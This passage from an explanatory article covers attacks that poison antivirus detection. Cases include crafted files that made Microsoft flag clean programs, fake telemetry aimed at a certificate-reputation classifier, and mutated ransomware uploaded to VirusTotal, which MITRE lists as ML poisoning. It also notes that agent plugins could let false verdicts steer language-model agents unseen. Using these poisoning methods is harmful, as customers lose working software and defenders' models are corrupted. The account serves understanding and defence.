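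This is reassuring only about reports sent through Tor. An attacker with a botnet could send false telemetry from thousands of ordinary internet addresses, which would be much harder to separate from honest reports. Elsewhere in their slides, Batchelder and Jia reported receiving suspect telemetry every month and listed Tor as a route for submitting both samples and telemetry. Evidently, they could not show that anyone had used the suspect telemetry to corrupt a decision.

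*Weaponized Antivirus* (2013), an unsigned blog copy of a journalist's account of a talk by Batchelder, gives a higher estimate. According to this account, Microsoft received about 10,000 "poisoned" files a month through sample sharing, and such files made up about 0.1% of its telemetry. The two waves in the slides total only about 2,300 files over seven months. Both figures could be right if Microsoft counted a file again each time another company passed it on, or if the higher figure included files from other sources. The dated counts in the slides are better evidence because the presenters published them themselves.

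### Two crafted files in an antivirus test

The crafted files also reached AV-Test, a German laboratory that compares antivirus products by running them against collections of malware. Two of the files were in its August 2013 test set. Andreas Marx of AV-Test investigated and traced the general route. Vendors give samples to aggregators, which pass them on to testers and other vendors. Testers select from what they receive, but they ultimately trust that a vendor's sample is malware.

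Two files would hardly change a product's score in a large test, but a product that correctly ignored them would seem to have missed two pieces of malware. A vendor that cared about its results would therefore have a reason to detect both, and other vendors could then take those detections as further evidence that the files were malicious. Batchelder and Jia warned that this artificially raised the value of such files and encouraged useless detections. If a file had been built to collide with a clean program, the detection could also cause a false positive.

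Ordinary sample exchange is enough to explain how the files reached AV-Test without anyone sending them there deliberately, since Batchelder and Jia mention that some vendors were sharing second-wave files with outside testers. The case shows how far a false sample could travel after one anonymous upload, and how little each recipient checked the files it got from the previous one.

### Similar files at other companies

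Other vendors told Reuters that they had received similar files. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers, with copies for different language versions. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, a former chief technology officer of AVG, said waves of bad samples came about four times a year for about four years. The last wave arrived at the beginning of 2013, and he said the problem stopped after AVG set up special filters and improved its detection engine.

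AVG's experience does not closely match Microsoft's. Its waves of crafted files began around 2009 and ended at about the time Microsoft's started. One attacker may have changed methods or targets, several people may have had the same idea, or AVG's filters may have blocked later waves so well that the company stopped noticing them. Batchelder and Jia spoke of "a new bad guy", but they could compare only the files they had.

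Kaspersky Lab (2015), the Russian antivirus company, said that it also had false positives in 2012, after an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. It told Reuters that the attack made its products misclassify files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Because it affected named programs from three companies, this incident may have been closer to a targeted attack than Microsoft's. It also happened several months before the printer case, which suggests that Microsoft was not the first large vendor affected.

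None of these accounts provides samples, dates and counts as complete as Microsoft's, but they make it unlikely that Batchelder and Jia mistook a fault specific to Microsoft for an attack on the industry. Security executives also told Reuters that the damage was hard to measure, because antivirus products produce false positives for many reasons and companies often catch them after only a few customers have had trouble.

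### The missing culprit

Microsoft never named whoever made the files, partly because Batchelder told his staff not to look. Its silence is therefore poor evidence for or against any suspect. "It doesn't really matter who it was," he told Reuters, explaining that the whole industry had relied on trust and needed to fix the weakness.

Leading vendors met privately during the Berlin conference to share information about the incidents and discuss possible motives, according to Kaspersky Lab. The Register's comment piece *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis* (2015) cites some of those present as saying that the vendors mostly blamed malware writers who wanted to disrupt antivirus engines or find out how they worked. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec said his company had investigated the attacks and had some suspects, but could not find out who was responsible.

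Malware writers had an interest in learning which signatures a vendor generates, and when, because they could then write malware that avoids them. A false positive could also help criminals indirectly if vendors stopped trusting one another's samples and took longer to share real ones. Ondrej Vlcek of Avast also suspected well-equipped malware writers, but thought they wanted to have some fun at the industry's expense.

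The uploader may also have been a security researcher or student. Gunter Ollmann, formerly of the security company IOActive, pointed out to The Register that both groups experiment with antivirus submissions. Two former Kaspersky employees later accused the company of running such attacks against rivals, but Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer case. Tor, the shared samples and the long chain of companies between the uploader and Microsoft would have hidden any of these people equally well.

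### A false signature or a poisoned model?

Jia and Batchelder said the crafted files had "poisoned" Microsoft's systems. The word is accurate if learning includes turning samples into new rules, in which case the incident counts as a causative availability attack.

There is no sign that the attack shifted the boundary of a trained statistical classifier. Microsoft's existing automation misjudged a crafted file, and the signature generator turned that misjudgement into a rule for every customer. The printer installer would still have disappeared even if a classifier had judged every other file correctly.

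The repair also fits this explanation. Microsoft could withdraw three detections within hours, whereas removing bad examples from a statistical model normally requires finding them and retraining the model. Microsoft later changed how it chose signatures and set their strength, how much credit it gave other vendors' detections, and how it monitored telemetry, but Batchelder and Jia don't mention any retraining.

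The crafted files could still have entered a training set later. Microsoft stored samples with their verdicts, and any model trained on that store might have learned from false labels. A few hundred files would probably have changed little, unless they were similar enough for a model to treat them as a separate family.

### Fake traffic and certificate reputation

Microsoft later reported attempts to poison trained models with fake telemetry. In *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Parikh, Treit and Stewart (2018) said the attackers wanted a classifier to treat certain malware as benign. This was a causative integrity attack, like a false "not spam" vote, whereas the 2013 attacker had made clean files look malicious.

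Their main example involved digital certificates. A software company can sign its programs with a certificate, which lets Windows check who published them and whether anyone has changed them since. Antivirus systems can also track each certificate's history. If many computers have long run programs signed with it without trouble, another program signed with it looks safer.

In the slides for the talk, Parikh, Stewart and Treit describe synthetic traffic designed to build a good reputation for a certificate quickly. An attacker could make it seem that many computers were using harmless software signed with his certificate, then use the certificate to sign malware once it had earned enough trust. Spammers similarly try to improve the score of a sending address before a campaign, but they imitate mail users instead of computers.

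The traffic targeted Windows 8. Microsoft first noticed it because the system could not classify an unusually high share of traffic. A graph in the slides shows this share for each version of Windows from mid-February to mid-March. It does not give the year, but the year must be 2016, because the dates include 29 February and one line is for Windows 10, which Microsoft released in 2015. While investigating, the team also found smaller attacks and attacks that used unsigned files.

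The attackers had guessed some of the main features the models used, namely time, traffic and the certificate. Microsoft responded by training complementary models on additional features, and together the models filtered the fake traffic out of the training data. A second graph, covering February to May 2017, compares the share of traffic the system could classify with and without the complementary models.

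Parikh and colleagues provide much better evidence of an attack on a trained model than the 2013 incident does, because they name the training data as the target. The effect is less clear. They called the activity suspected tampering, said attackers were "attempting" the poisoning, and gave no example of malware that reached customers because of it. The large unclassified share suggests that Microsoft noticed much of the fake traffic before classifying it as clean. The smaller attacks may have been harder to see, since they would not have shifted the figures for a whole version of Windows.

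## Tests of whether antivirus vendors copy one another's verdicts

If twenty antivirus vendors copy every detection made by another vendor, an attacker who tricks that vendor into flagging a clean file causes twenty-one false positives after studying only one product. Whoever sent the crafted files to Microsoft in 2013 seems to have relied on this copying. By then, vendors had been accusing one another of copying for several years, and some had planted harmless files to prove it.

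Copying is hard to prove from outside. ESET's research team noted in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that when a scanner misses a file that others detect, VirusTotal sends the file to the scanner's vendor. The vendor may analyse the file and reach its own verdict, or add a detection because the others did. In both cases, VirusTotal's page shows only that more products now flag the file. Harmless files make a better test than malware because a sound analysis should never end in a detection, but the tester still has to rule out several vendors making the same mistake independently.

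### Kaspersky's twenty files

Kaspersky presented the best-known test to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. According to Reuters, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it regarded them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous.

Magnus Kalkuhl, the Kaspersky analyst who gave the presentation, gives a fuller account in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. A German computer magazine ran the original test in 2009 with one clean file. It asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for the file and then uploaded it to VirusTotal, where more than 20 scanners flagged it some months later. Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 clean files of its own, adding false detections for ten of them, and re-uploaded all 20 over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten falsely detected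 files.

Reuters therefore left out half of the files. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) says the magazine made the ten files, apparently merging the two tests. Kalkuhl's version is the most reliable because he wrote it within weeks of the presentation. It also agrees with a 2015 Kaspersky statement, quoted in *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors*, that mentions 20 samples.

The other ten files could have served as a control group. Kaspersky made them and uploaded them with the rest, but without a false detection. If no other vendor flagged them, Kaspersky's verdict almost certainly set off the detections of the first ten. If several vendors did, the files themselves probably looked suspicious. Kalkuhl's article gives no result for them. He conceded that aggressive heuristics (rules that flag suspicious-looking files) had probably caused some of the detections, but he thought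 other scanners' verdicts had obviously influenced some of the results.

Heuristics may explain some of the detections. The journalist Larry Seltzer reported that at least two products also flagged a "hello world" program, a beginner's exercise that prints a greeting, built with the same compiler and settings. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, leaves recognisable traces in its output, and these products may have reacted to those traces without copying anybody's verdict. WeLiveSecurity also suggested that a vendor might have written a heuristic rule of this kind because of Kaspersky's false detections. In that case Kaspersky would have influenced the vendor, but less directly than the demonstration implied.

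The figure of 14 also makes the copying look more uniform than it was. ESET's researchers pointed out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files, whereas a company that automatically followed Kaspersky should have flagged all ten. At least one vendor called the files merely "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. ESET competed with Kaspersky, but said its own product had flagged none of the files. Kaspersky gave the files to the journalists, who could check the detections themselves but could not learn from them why a vendor had flagged a file.

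Kalkuhl blamed product tests for the copying. Testers often ran hundreds of thousands of files and could check only some of them by hand. They classified the rest by source and by how many scanners flagged them. This gave vendors an incentive to flag clean files too, as they did when crafted files reached AV-Test in 2013. ESET's researchers mentioned a much smaller test whose organisers had counted a file as malicious if four or more scanners detected it. Kalkuhl admitted that Kaspersky, too, had sometimes flagged files because of other vendors' verdicts.

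Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley soon published a joint statement on Securelist, *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that false positives could pass from vendor to vendor and bias product tests, and that VirusTotal was not to blame because its operators had never endorsed using it to validate samples. ESET had questioned the method and the numbers but did not dispute that the problem existed.

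### A wrong name as a tracer

Panda, another vendor, accidentally recorded better evidence of copying. In March 2010 it published a harmless program, PandaCloudTestFile.exe, and set its servers to flag it so that customers could check whether their antivirus could reach those servers. A day later, Symantec's product flagged the file as suspicious because few people had it.

On 20 March Kaspersky gave the file a signature named Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl. Bredolab was a family of real malware unrelated to Panda's program. By mid-May another 22 scanners on the list in Panda Security's *Automated false positives* had flagged the file, and 14 of them used the name Bredolab. Two of these, Fortinet and Quick Heal, repeated the suffix "djl", which identifies a particular variant.

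The shared name is stronger evidence than a count of detections. Analysts at several companies might separately mistake a clean program for malware, but they would probably not choose the same wrong family, let alone the same variant. A heuristic usually gives a vague name, as Norman's product did when it called the file "Suspicious". Two smaller products, TheHacker and VBA32, shared a different suffix, "dmb", so one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third.

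The 22 scanners' verdicts were not all independent. Three of the scanners belonged to McAfee and two to Trend Micro, and some of the others may have run the same detection engine under different brands. A vendor that borrowed another's name for a file may still have done its own analysis, wrongly judged the file malicious and then looked up what others called it.

Kaspersky had complained about copying in January, and by March it appeared to be the source of a mistake that was spreading. It had removed the signature by 3 June. Panda cautioned that customers might never have seen some of these detections, because products on their computers had extra checks, such as lists of known clean programs.

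### Dr.Web's files and a test with a control group

Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian antivirus vendor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2015 about a test the company had run more than three years earlier. Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories, explained that they were harmless and asked how the laboratories' systems classified them. The laboratories quickly replied that seven antivirus products flagged the files. Sharov said that half of the products were flagging them a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

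Since Dr.Web planted no false verdict, the first seven detections must have had some other cause. The modification itself may have looked suspicious, and if it fooled seven scanners, it could have fooled more without any copying. Sharov also didn't give the total number of products. If the laboratory used 14, the first seven were already half and no others had followed, but if it used 40, another 13 had flagged the files. He did not name the products, describe the modification or mention any comparison files. His account supports the claim that many products flagged clean files, but it is little evidence of why they did.

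Eddy Willems, an independent security specialist, reported a better-controlled test in September 2025. He examined Ultra AV, a product to which many of Kaspersky's American customers had been switched. He told Acohido, in *Is your antivirus catching fresh threats — or just echoing VirusTotal?*, that he made two sets of copies of malware that Ultra AV already detected, changing a single byte in each copy. The copies behaved like the originals, but Ultra AV missed all of them.

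Willems uploaded five copies from one set to VirusTotal from a separate computer, and scanned both sets daily on the machine with Ultra AV. By the fourth day Ultra AV had flagged three of the five, and on the fifth day it flagged the other two. It flagged none of the copies he had not uploaded.

The comparison makes it very likely that the uploads led to the detections, but it does not show whether Ultra AV's supplier copied a verdict or obtained the files and analysed them. The detections were correct, since the files were malware. But Ultra AV still missed copies that differed by one byte, so it had probably blocklisted those exact files, which takes very little analysis. The company did not deny relying on shared information and told Willems that this was "actually a positive for consumers".

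His test covers one product and five files. To find out whether a false verdict would spread the same way, someone would have to repeat the test with clean files, plant a false detection for half of them, and report what happened to the other half.

### Is it reasonable to trust a rival's verdict?

Vendors have reason to trust each other. In the comments on the KrebsOnSecurity article, Kurt Wismer argued that a file a competent rival has already classified is much less likely to be rubbish than a file from any other source. He said companies that work together should divide the labour instead of all analysing the same samples. Another commenter put the number of new samples at more than 100,000 a day and thought no company could analyse them all. A company whose analysts repeated a rival's work would leave its customers unprotected against some malware in the meantime.

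Another participant replied that customers expect a vendor to confirm that a file is malicious before blocking it on their network. Sharov agreed and said that a company that analysed every file itself would never be fooled this way. That is too optimistic, since Microsoft ran its own automated analysis on the crafted files in 2013 and still misjudged them.

Suppose ten vendors each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a particular clean file. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five of them flag it is about one in 41 million. If the other nine copy one vendor, the chance is one in 100, and a user who sees ten detections learns only one vendor's opinion. Even without copying, real errors are never fully independent, because vendors use similar methods.

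Wismer's argument is strongest for honest mistakes, which are rare among good vendors, but an attacker can concentrate on fooling the vendor that others trust most. Wismer accepted that attacks on the industry had forced companies to reconsider how much they trusted each other's classifications. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because vendors had grown less willing to accept a competitor's verdict as final.

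A vendor can also act on a rival's verdict provisionally. WeLiveSecurity considered a short-term "suspicious" flag defensible and noted that a company might remove it after manual analysis. Customers would get quick protection from real malware, and a copied mistake would last only until somebody checked the file. This works only if vendors check the files they flag, and Panda's harmless file was still gaining new detections two months after Kaspersky's mistake.

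### Which scanners move together

Researchers have also looked for copying in verdicts on ordinary VirusTotal submissions. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked the verdicts of 65 engines, the scanners that vendors supply to the service, on 14,423 Windows files first submitted on 31 August 2018. About half of the files were flagged by at least one engine that day, and the rest by none. They then had the engines rescan every file daily for 396 days.

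G Data, Bitdefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, eScan and ESET gave very similar sequences of verdicts and formed one tight cluster. In a smaller experiment, Zhu and colleagues tracked 2,071 Android apps for 46 days and found the same cluster, but without ESET. Some engines also tended to change their verdicts after others had changed theirs. F-Secure was easily influenced on Windows files but was among the influential engines on Android apps, so an engine's influence may depend on the type of file.

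*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) interprets these results as evidence of widespread copying in the antivirus industry. Zhu and colleagues, however, warned that one engine may follow another without copying it, because both may use the same outside blocklist and one may react more slowly. Licensing could also explain a tight cluster, because vendors license each other's engines, and two products with the same engine would change their verdicts together even if neither looked at VirusTotal.

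To check their results on files of known status, Zhu and colleagues prepared 120 disguised copies of ransomware and 236 harmless programs. The strong relationships between leading and following engines reappeared, but mainly for the ransomware. This does not prove copying, because a slow vendor that analyzes real malware independently also ends up agreeing with a fast one. Copied false verdicts should have shown up among the harmless programs, but if copying is only occasional, a sample of 236 files from a few sources could easily contain no examples of it.

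The harmless programs are also relevant to Dr.Web's test because they show that several good scanners can be wrong about the same modified clean file without copying one another. The researchers had obfuscated the code of 80 of the programs, as both malware writers and legitimate companies do. Four of the nine engines that earlier researchers had picked as especially reliable produced many false positives on such files.

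A false verdict on VirusTotal may never reach a vendor's customers. Zhu and colleagues installed the desktop products of 36 vendors and compared them with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. For all 36 vendors, the two disagreed on at least some malware, and for 26 the desktop product was more precise, meaning that a larger share of its detections were correct. In 2019, Peng and colleagues had studied VirusTotal's checks of web addresses for about a month and found that vendors' engines there detected fewer phishing sites than the vendors' own services. Neither comparison shows who copies whom, but both show that VirusTotal's public results are a poor guide to what a customer's computer would block.

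The 2022 paper describes earlier work on 734,000 programs and about 80 engines, which found some groups of highly correlated engines but no overall consensus. If the whole industry followed one leader, the engines would agree far more often. Correlations can identify vendors worth testing, but showing that one of them copied a mistake still requires a planted file.

### Who relies on the verdicts now

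Academic researchers use the antivirus verdicts on VirusTotal to label files for training and testing malware detectors. VirusTotal does not decide whether an app is malicious, as *Maat* (2020) points out, so researchers choose how many engines must flag it, often by intuition. Of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, which means one vendor's false positive could create a wrong training label.

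A higher threshold helps less than it seems to if the engines are not independent. Fifteen of the papers used a fixed threshold of five or more detections. A mistake shared by G Data, Bitdefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and eScan would meet a threshold of five. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give less weight to engines whose verdicts are correlated. They also found that 104 of the 115 papers used only one day's results, so a mistake that a vendor later corrected could stay in a dataset permanently.

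Eugene Kaspersky (2016), in *Darwinism in IT Security, pt. 3*, complained of start-ups whose whole business depended on getting other vendors' detections from VirusTotal. That year, VirusTotal began requiring scanning companies to contribute a scanner. This rule makes copying harder for companies that have no scanner, but it does not stop a company with a weak scanner from copying stronger ones.

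Software developers can consult VirusTotal before they install add-ons. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced that a partner's AI system would give verdicts on extensions for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. In April 2026 VirusTotal had also described an interface for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It also described two experimental plugins built on that interface, which are community projects and not official VirusTotal releases.

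One plugin works with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. It scans files as they appear in the folders the agent uses, and can quarantine known malware and block suspicious programs from running. The other plugin, for the Hermes agent, adds VirusTotal's verdict on a file to the text the language model reads before deciding what to do next. A false verdict could lead an agent to avoid or discard a harmless file without a person seeing the decision.

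The Hermes plugin blocks files only if the user turns that option on, and then only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged. A crafted copy of a printer installer would not make the plugin block the genuine installer, because the two files differ. But if a vendor wrote a signature that also matched the genuine installer, as Microsoft did in 2013, VirusTotal could flag the installer, and the plugin could then block it.

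## The allegation that Kaspersky sabotaged its rivals

Two former employees accused Kaspersky Lab, the Russian vendor that complained publicly about verdict copying in 2010, of secretly exploiting the practice. Joseph Menn (2015) broke the story for Reuters on 14 August in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said the company had begun tricking competitors into flagging harmless files more than ten years earlier, and named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. Both spoke anonymously and said they were among the few people who knew about the operation.

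According to the two sources, Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder and chief executive, ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were imitating his software instead of doing their own research. "Eugene considered this stealing," one of them said. In the full story, carried by Lincoln Daily News, they also said the company chose its targets partly to gain market share. They said it attacked Microsoft because many smaller vendors followed Microsoft's detections.

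The sources said that company researchers worked on sabotage for weeks or months at a time, mostly reverse-engineering rivals' products to learn how to make them flag good files. In one technique they described, engineers added bad code to a common program and sent the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival would flag the altered file and, if the two were similar enough, the genuine program too. By this account, Kaspersky Lab acted as a low-access contributor.

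The two former employees said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013, and that the company stepped it up after its complaints about copying had changed little. The dates only loosely fit that sequence, because the company presented its complaint to journalists in January 2010, after the peak had supposedly begun. A larger weakness is that the sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and gave no file, date or false detection that another vendor could check against its own records.

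Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had already told Reuters that unknown people were trying to induce false positives in their products. When Menn asked in August about Kaspersky Lab, Microsoft's Dennis Batchelder and an AVG executive declined to comment, and Ondrej Vlcek of Avast did not reply. Their earlier accounts are evidence that someone attacked these companies, but not that Kaspersky Lab did. Their silence is hard to interpret, because Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit and may have had nothing to add, and all three companies had reason to be careful about accusing a competitor in public.

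### The emails about AVG

Reuters followed up on 28 August with a story about leaked emails, which The Moscow Times ran as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. In an email dated 23 July 2009, Eugene Kaspersky accused AVG of poaching his staff and wrote, "More and more I get the desire to smack them with their falses," meaning false positives. On 7 October he urged his team to consider "rubbing them out in the outhouse", a phrase Vladimir Putin had used to threaten Chechen rebels. The next day he complained that AVG would go public and earn a billion, and wrote that his company would definitely use "rubbing out", along with other methods.

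The July email could be read innocently. The German magazine ran its copying test that year, so "smack them with their falses" could mean publicly embarrassing AVG by showing that it copied other vendors' mistakes.

A post on a Russian forum gives some support to this reading. *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (Schneier, 2015) reprinted part of Menn's story, and a reader responded by quoting the post, which he dated to 2012 and attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. Its author called AVG and Avast scoundrels and said that his company had presented figures on copying to market analysts that February, because investors in the two companies deserved the truth. If the post is genuine, Eugene Kaspersky was openly attacking AVG's reputation while it and Avast were selling shares or planning to. The post also gives a test result missing from the company's published account: no other vendor flagged the harmless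 files for which Kaspersky Lab had not added a detection.

The October emails are harder to explain this way because they describe harm already done to a competitor. Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the company had tried "rubbing out" in China in 2002 and 2003 and had dislodged one of the market leaders there. He called that attack a "rubber bomb", after a Russian joke about an explosive that keeps bouncing and doing more damage, and doubted that business in China would have gone so well without it. He did not name the competitor or explain the method.

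A former Kaspersky Lab employee told Reuters anonymously that the target was Jiangmin, then one of China's biggest antivirus companies. Two former Jiangmin engineers and a Chinese expert who had worked with both companies, also speaking anonymously, said that Jiangmin copied Kaspersky Lab's malware detections. Only the expert described the retaliation. He said that after threats and licensing talks failed, Kaspersky Lab faked some detections in China so that Jiangmin would copy them and cause trouble on its customers' computers. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment.

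The alleged Chinese attack used a false entry in the vendor's own detection data, with no doctored program or anonymous upload. Such an entry affects only competitors that copy the data, so several of Schneier's readers thought the trap was fair. They argued that a company may put what it likes into its own signatures and that anyone who copies them does so at their own risk. That argument does not cover doctored files on VirusTotal, which also reach vendors that have copied nothing. In both cases, the people who lose files or working programs are customers, who had no part in the dispute.

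Kaspersky Lab (2015) answered the second story in a short statement, saying that the emails "may not be legitimate", that they came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda, and that Reuters had taken "supposed statements" out of context. It repeated that it had never run a secret campaign of this kind. But it did not deny that Eugene Kaspersky had written the emails, and it did not supply the context it said was missing. Outsiders have only the sentences that Reuters quoted, so they cannot check the surrounding messages or the technical records that might expose a forgery.

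If the emails are genuine, they are better evidence than the former employees' recollections, because they date from 2009 and come from the man accused of giving the orders. They would show that he wanted to use false positives against AVG and believed a similar attack had worked in China. However, Reuters acknowledged that they do not confirm an attack on AVG, and none of the quoted passages mentions Microsoft or Avast.

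### The company's denial and the November 2012 incident

Kaspersky Lab denied the original allegation and called such conduct "unethical, dishonest and illegal". It acknowledged only its 2010 copying test, which it described as a one-time experiment with files that did nothing. The former employees' allegation involved copies of programs that people used, so rivals' antivirus software could have removed those programs from customers' computers. The test files posed no such risk because nobody had installed them.

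Eugene Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "complete nonsense" in a blog post, *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. He said that Reuters had mixed fiction with real events in which his company had been a victim. For several months in 2012, its laboratory received slightly altered copies of legitimate programs through VirusTotal and other exchanges: the Steam client, Mail.ru's game center and Tencent's chat program QQ. Somebody had added pieces of malicious code exactly where automated systems would look for it. Kaspersky Lab's system judged the copies malicious and stored them, several dozen in all.

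The stored copies caused no false positives until November, after the programs' makers had released updates. The system then classified the new versions as malicious because they closely resembled files in its malware database. Eugene Kaspersky did not explain why the older versions had not been flagged, but the company may have had them on a list of known clean files, which would not yet have included the new versions.

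Unlike the faulty signature generation at Microsoft, this mechanism compares a new file with stored, labelled examples, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Such a classifier, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, gives each new item the label of the most similar items it has stored. Storing a falsely labelled example is enough to corrupt it, with no retraining. Eugene Kaspersky's description is too brief to establish whether his company's system learned in this way or followed a fixed similarity rule. The company said it upgraded its detection algorithms afterwards.

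The incident is a serious point in the company's favour. If an outsider fooled Kaspersky Lab in 2012, at least one other party was making doctored files of the kind that the former employees described. The company would also have gained nothing by blocking Steam for its own customers. It probably did not invent the false positives, since many people would have noticed if their antivirus blocked such popular programs. Their cause is harder to check because Kaspersky Lab declined to give Reuters copies of the samples or further details, according to The Moscow Times. Its account of the attack is therefore no better documented than its accusers' account. The company could also have attacked others before or after 2012, even if it was a victim that year.

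Kaspersky recalled two theories from the private meeting of vendors in 2013. One was that another antivirus company was responsible, and the other was that a powerful malware author was adjusting his programs to escape detection. The Register's informants remembered malware writers as the favoured explanation. Kaspersky's company told Reuters that it did not believe any antivirus vendor was responsible, because such attacks would harm the whole industry. By his account, however, some vendors had considered that possibility two years before the former employees' claims appeared.

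### Doubts from competitors

Some who doubted the story had no commercial reason to defend Kaspersky Lab. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec said that Kaspersky was not among his company's suspects. The Register reported his remark and argued that sabotage would have been against Kaspersky's interests, because the company depended on samples that its rivals would have stopped sharing if they had caught it. Symantec had studied the attacks, which gives O'Murchu's remark some weight, but it never found out who was responsible and so could not confidently rule anyone out.

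Boris Sharov of Dr.Web, Kaspersky Lab's main competitor in Russia, told KrebsOnSecurity that it was not clear to him that Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked another vendor. His reason, that such an attack cannot work on a company without "the infrastructure behind it", is cryptic. He had just explained that a good vendor needs its own staff, machines and databases to check files, so he may have meant that companies without them had only themselves to blame. If so, his reason does not help establish whether anyone attacked them.

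Sharov also questioned why the anonymous sources had come forward when relations between Russia and the United States were getting worse. The timing is a reason to question their motives, and Kaspersky called them disgruntled, but it is weak evidence that they were lying. Menn had been interviewing antivirus executives about false positives since at least April, months before the story appeared in August.

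One of Schneier's readers raised a technical objection, signing as Vesselin Bontchev. That is the name of a well-known Bulgarian antivirus researcher, but anyone could have used it. He argued that nobody can force a particular competitor's product to flag a particular clean program, because the attacker doesn't control which part of a doctored file the competitor will use for its signature. The attacker can only send files to the whole industry and hope it works, he argued. He added that the attack had worked on Kaspersky Lab's own product in 2013.

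His argument fits the first wave of files at Microsoft better than the second, which had forged checksums. The former employees also said researchers spent months studying rivals' products, which is how an attacker would learn what a signature generator selects. A company that only wanted to "provide some problems" for its rivals, as one source put it, could have tolerated many failures.

### Why matching technique and dates do not identify the attacker

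The method that the former employees described closely resembles what Microsoft saw in 2013, and AVG's waves of bad samples came during the alleged peak. Neither match confirms the allegation, because others could have used the same technique. It required only a copy of the targeted product, some skill and an upload page. The copying test had drawn attention to the industry's trust in shared verdicts by January 2010, and malware writers already studied antivirus products. The alleged peak also lasted about four years, so it would overlap with almost any campaign of the period.

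Suppose an investigator starts by giving Kaspersky Lab a 20 percent chance of having made a particular batch of files. If it did make them, the technique and dates would certainly match the allegation. If somebody else made them, they might still match 90 percent of the time. The probability that Kaspersky Lab was responsible, given a match, is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22.

The match raised the investigator's estimate by only two percentage points. A detail that other suspects would produce just 5 percent of the time would have raised it to about 83 percent.

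The former employees could also have described the technique accurately without having seen their company use it. Kaspersky Lab had received doctored files itself, and Microsoft had explained its own case to the industry in October 2013. Details that only the attacker could know, such as the contents of a file before anyone uploaded it, would be stronger evidence. Researchers who spent months on sabotage would presumably have left behind test files, tools and work assignments. A crafted file on a company computer, reliably dated before its first appearance on VirusTotal, would tie the company to an attack.

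### What has emerged since 2015

No court finding, named witness or published sample appears to have confirmed or refuted the allegation since 2015. Three days after the first story, bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software* (2015) noted that Reuters had offered no further evidence. The emails are still the only substantial addition.

Kaspersky Lab went to court in the United States over a separate matter, a 2017 order from the Department of Homeland Security that required federal agencies to remove its products. The company complained that the department had relied on "uncorroborated and often anonymously sourced media reports". The dispute concerned the security of government computers, so a ruling for either side would not have settled whether Kaspersky Lab had sabotaged its rivals.

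A heavily redacted 2017 memo from the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) mentions the allegation but attributes it to international media, and the legible text contains no independent evidence for it. Readers transcribed the memo below Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (2024). ODNI's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users’ Data to Russian Intelligence Collection*, from September 2023, leaves out the sabotage claim and instead cites Russian law and the company's ties to Russian intelligence. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from providing its antivirus software in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024).

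The allegation became more dramatic as people repeated it. Menn's sources spoke of "important" files and of software commonly found on PCs. Within three days, bit-tech reported that the files included parts of Windows whose removal would make a computer unusable. The 2017 memo also described some of them as essential to the operating system. In the best-documented case of this kind, in 2013, Microsoft's customers lost only printer software and a small utility, and Reuters had no evidence that Kaspersky Lab was involved.

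## The altered ransomware samples uploaded to VirusTotal

Around 2020, researchers at the American antivirus vendor McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. They found that somebody had uploaded many samples of the family to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples appeared to be altered copies of a single program, and some did not run. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, lists the case as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It says the samples poisoned the data that machine learning models use to recognise the family, but it gives much better evidence for the uploads than for this effect.

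### One program in many versions

The samples all contained the same strings, or readable text such as messages and file names. They also had the same compile time, the date a compiler writes into a program when building it. Only the code differed, and the samples were 74 to 98 percent similar. Rebuilding the ransomware from its source code would normally have given each version a new compile time, so the uploader had probably altered one finished program many times.

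McAfee's team concluded that the uploader had used metame, a publicly available tool that replaces a program's machine instructions with others that should have the same effect. For example, a program can set a storage slot in the processor to zero by subtracting the slot's value from itself or by combining the value with itself in an "exclusive or" operation. Swapping one for the other changes the code but not the strings or the compile time. The program can break if the tool treats stored data as instructions, or if later code relies on a side effect of a replaced instruction.

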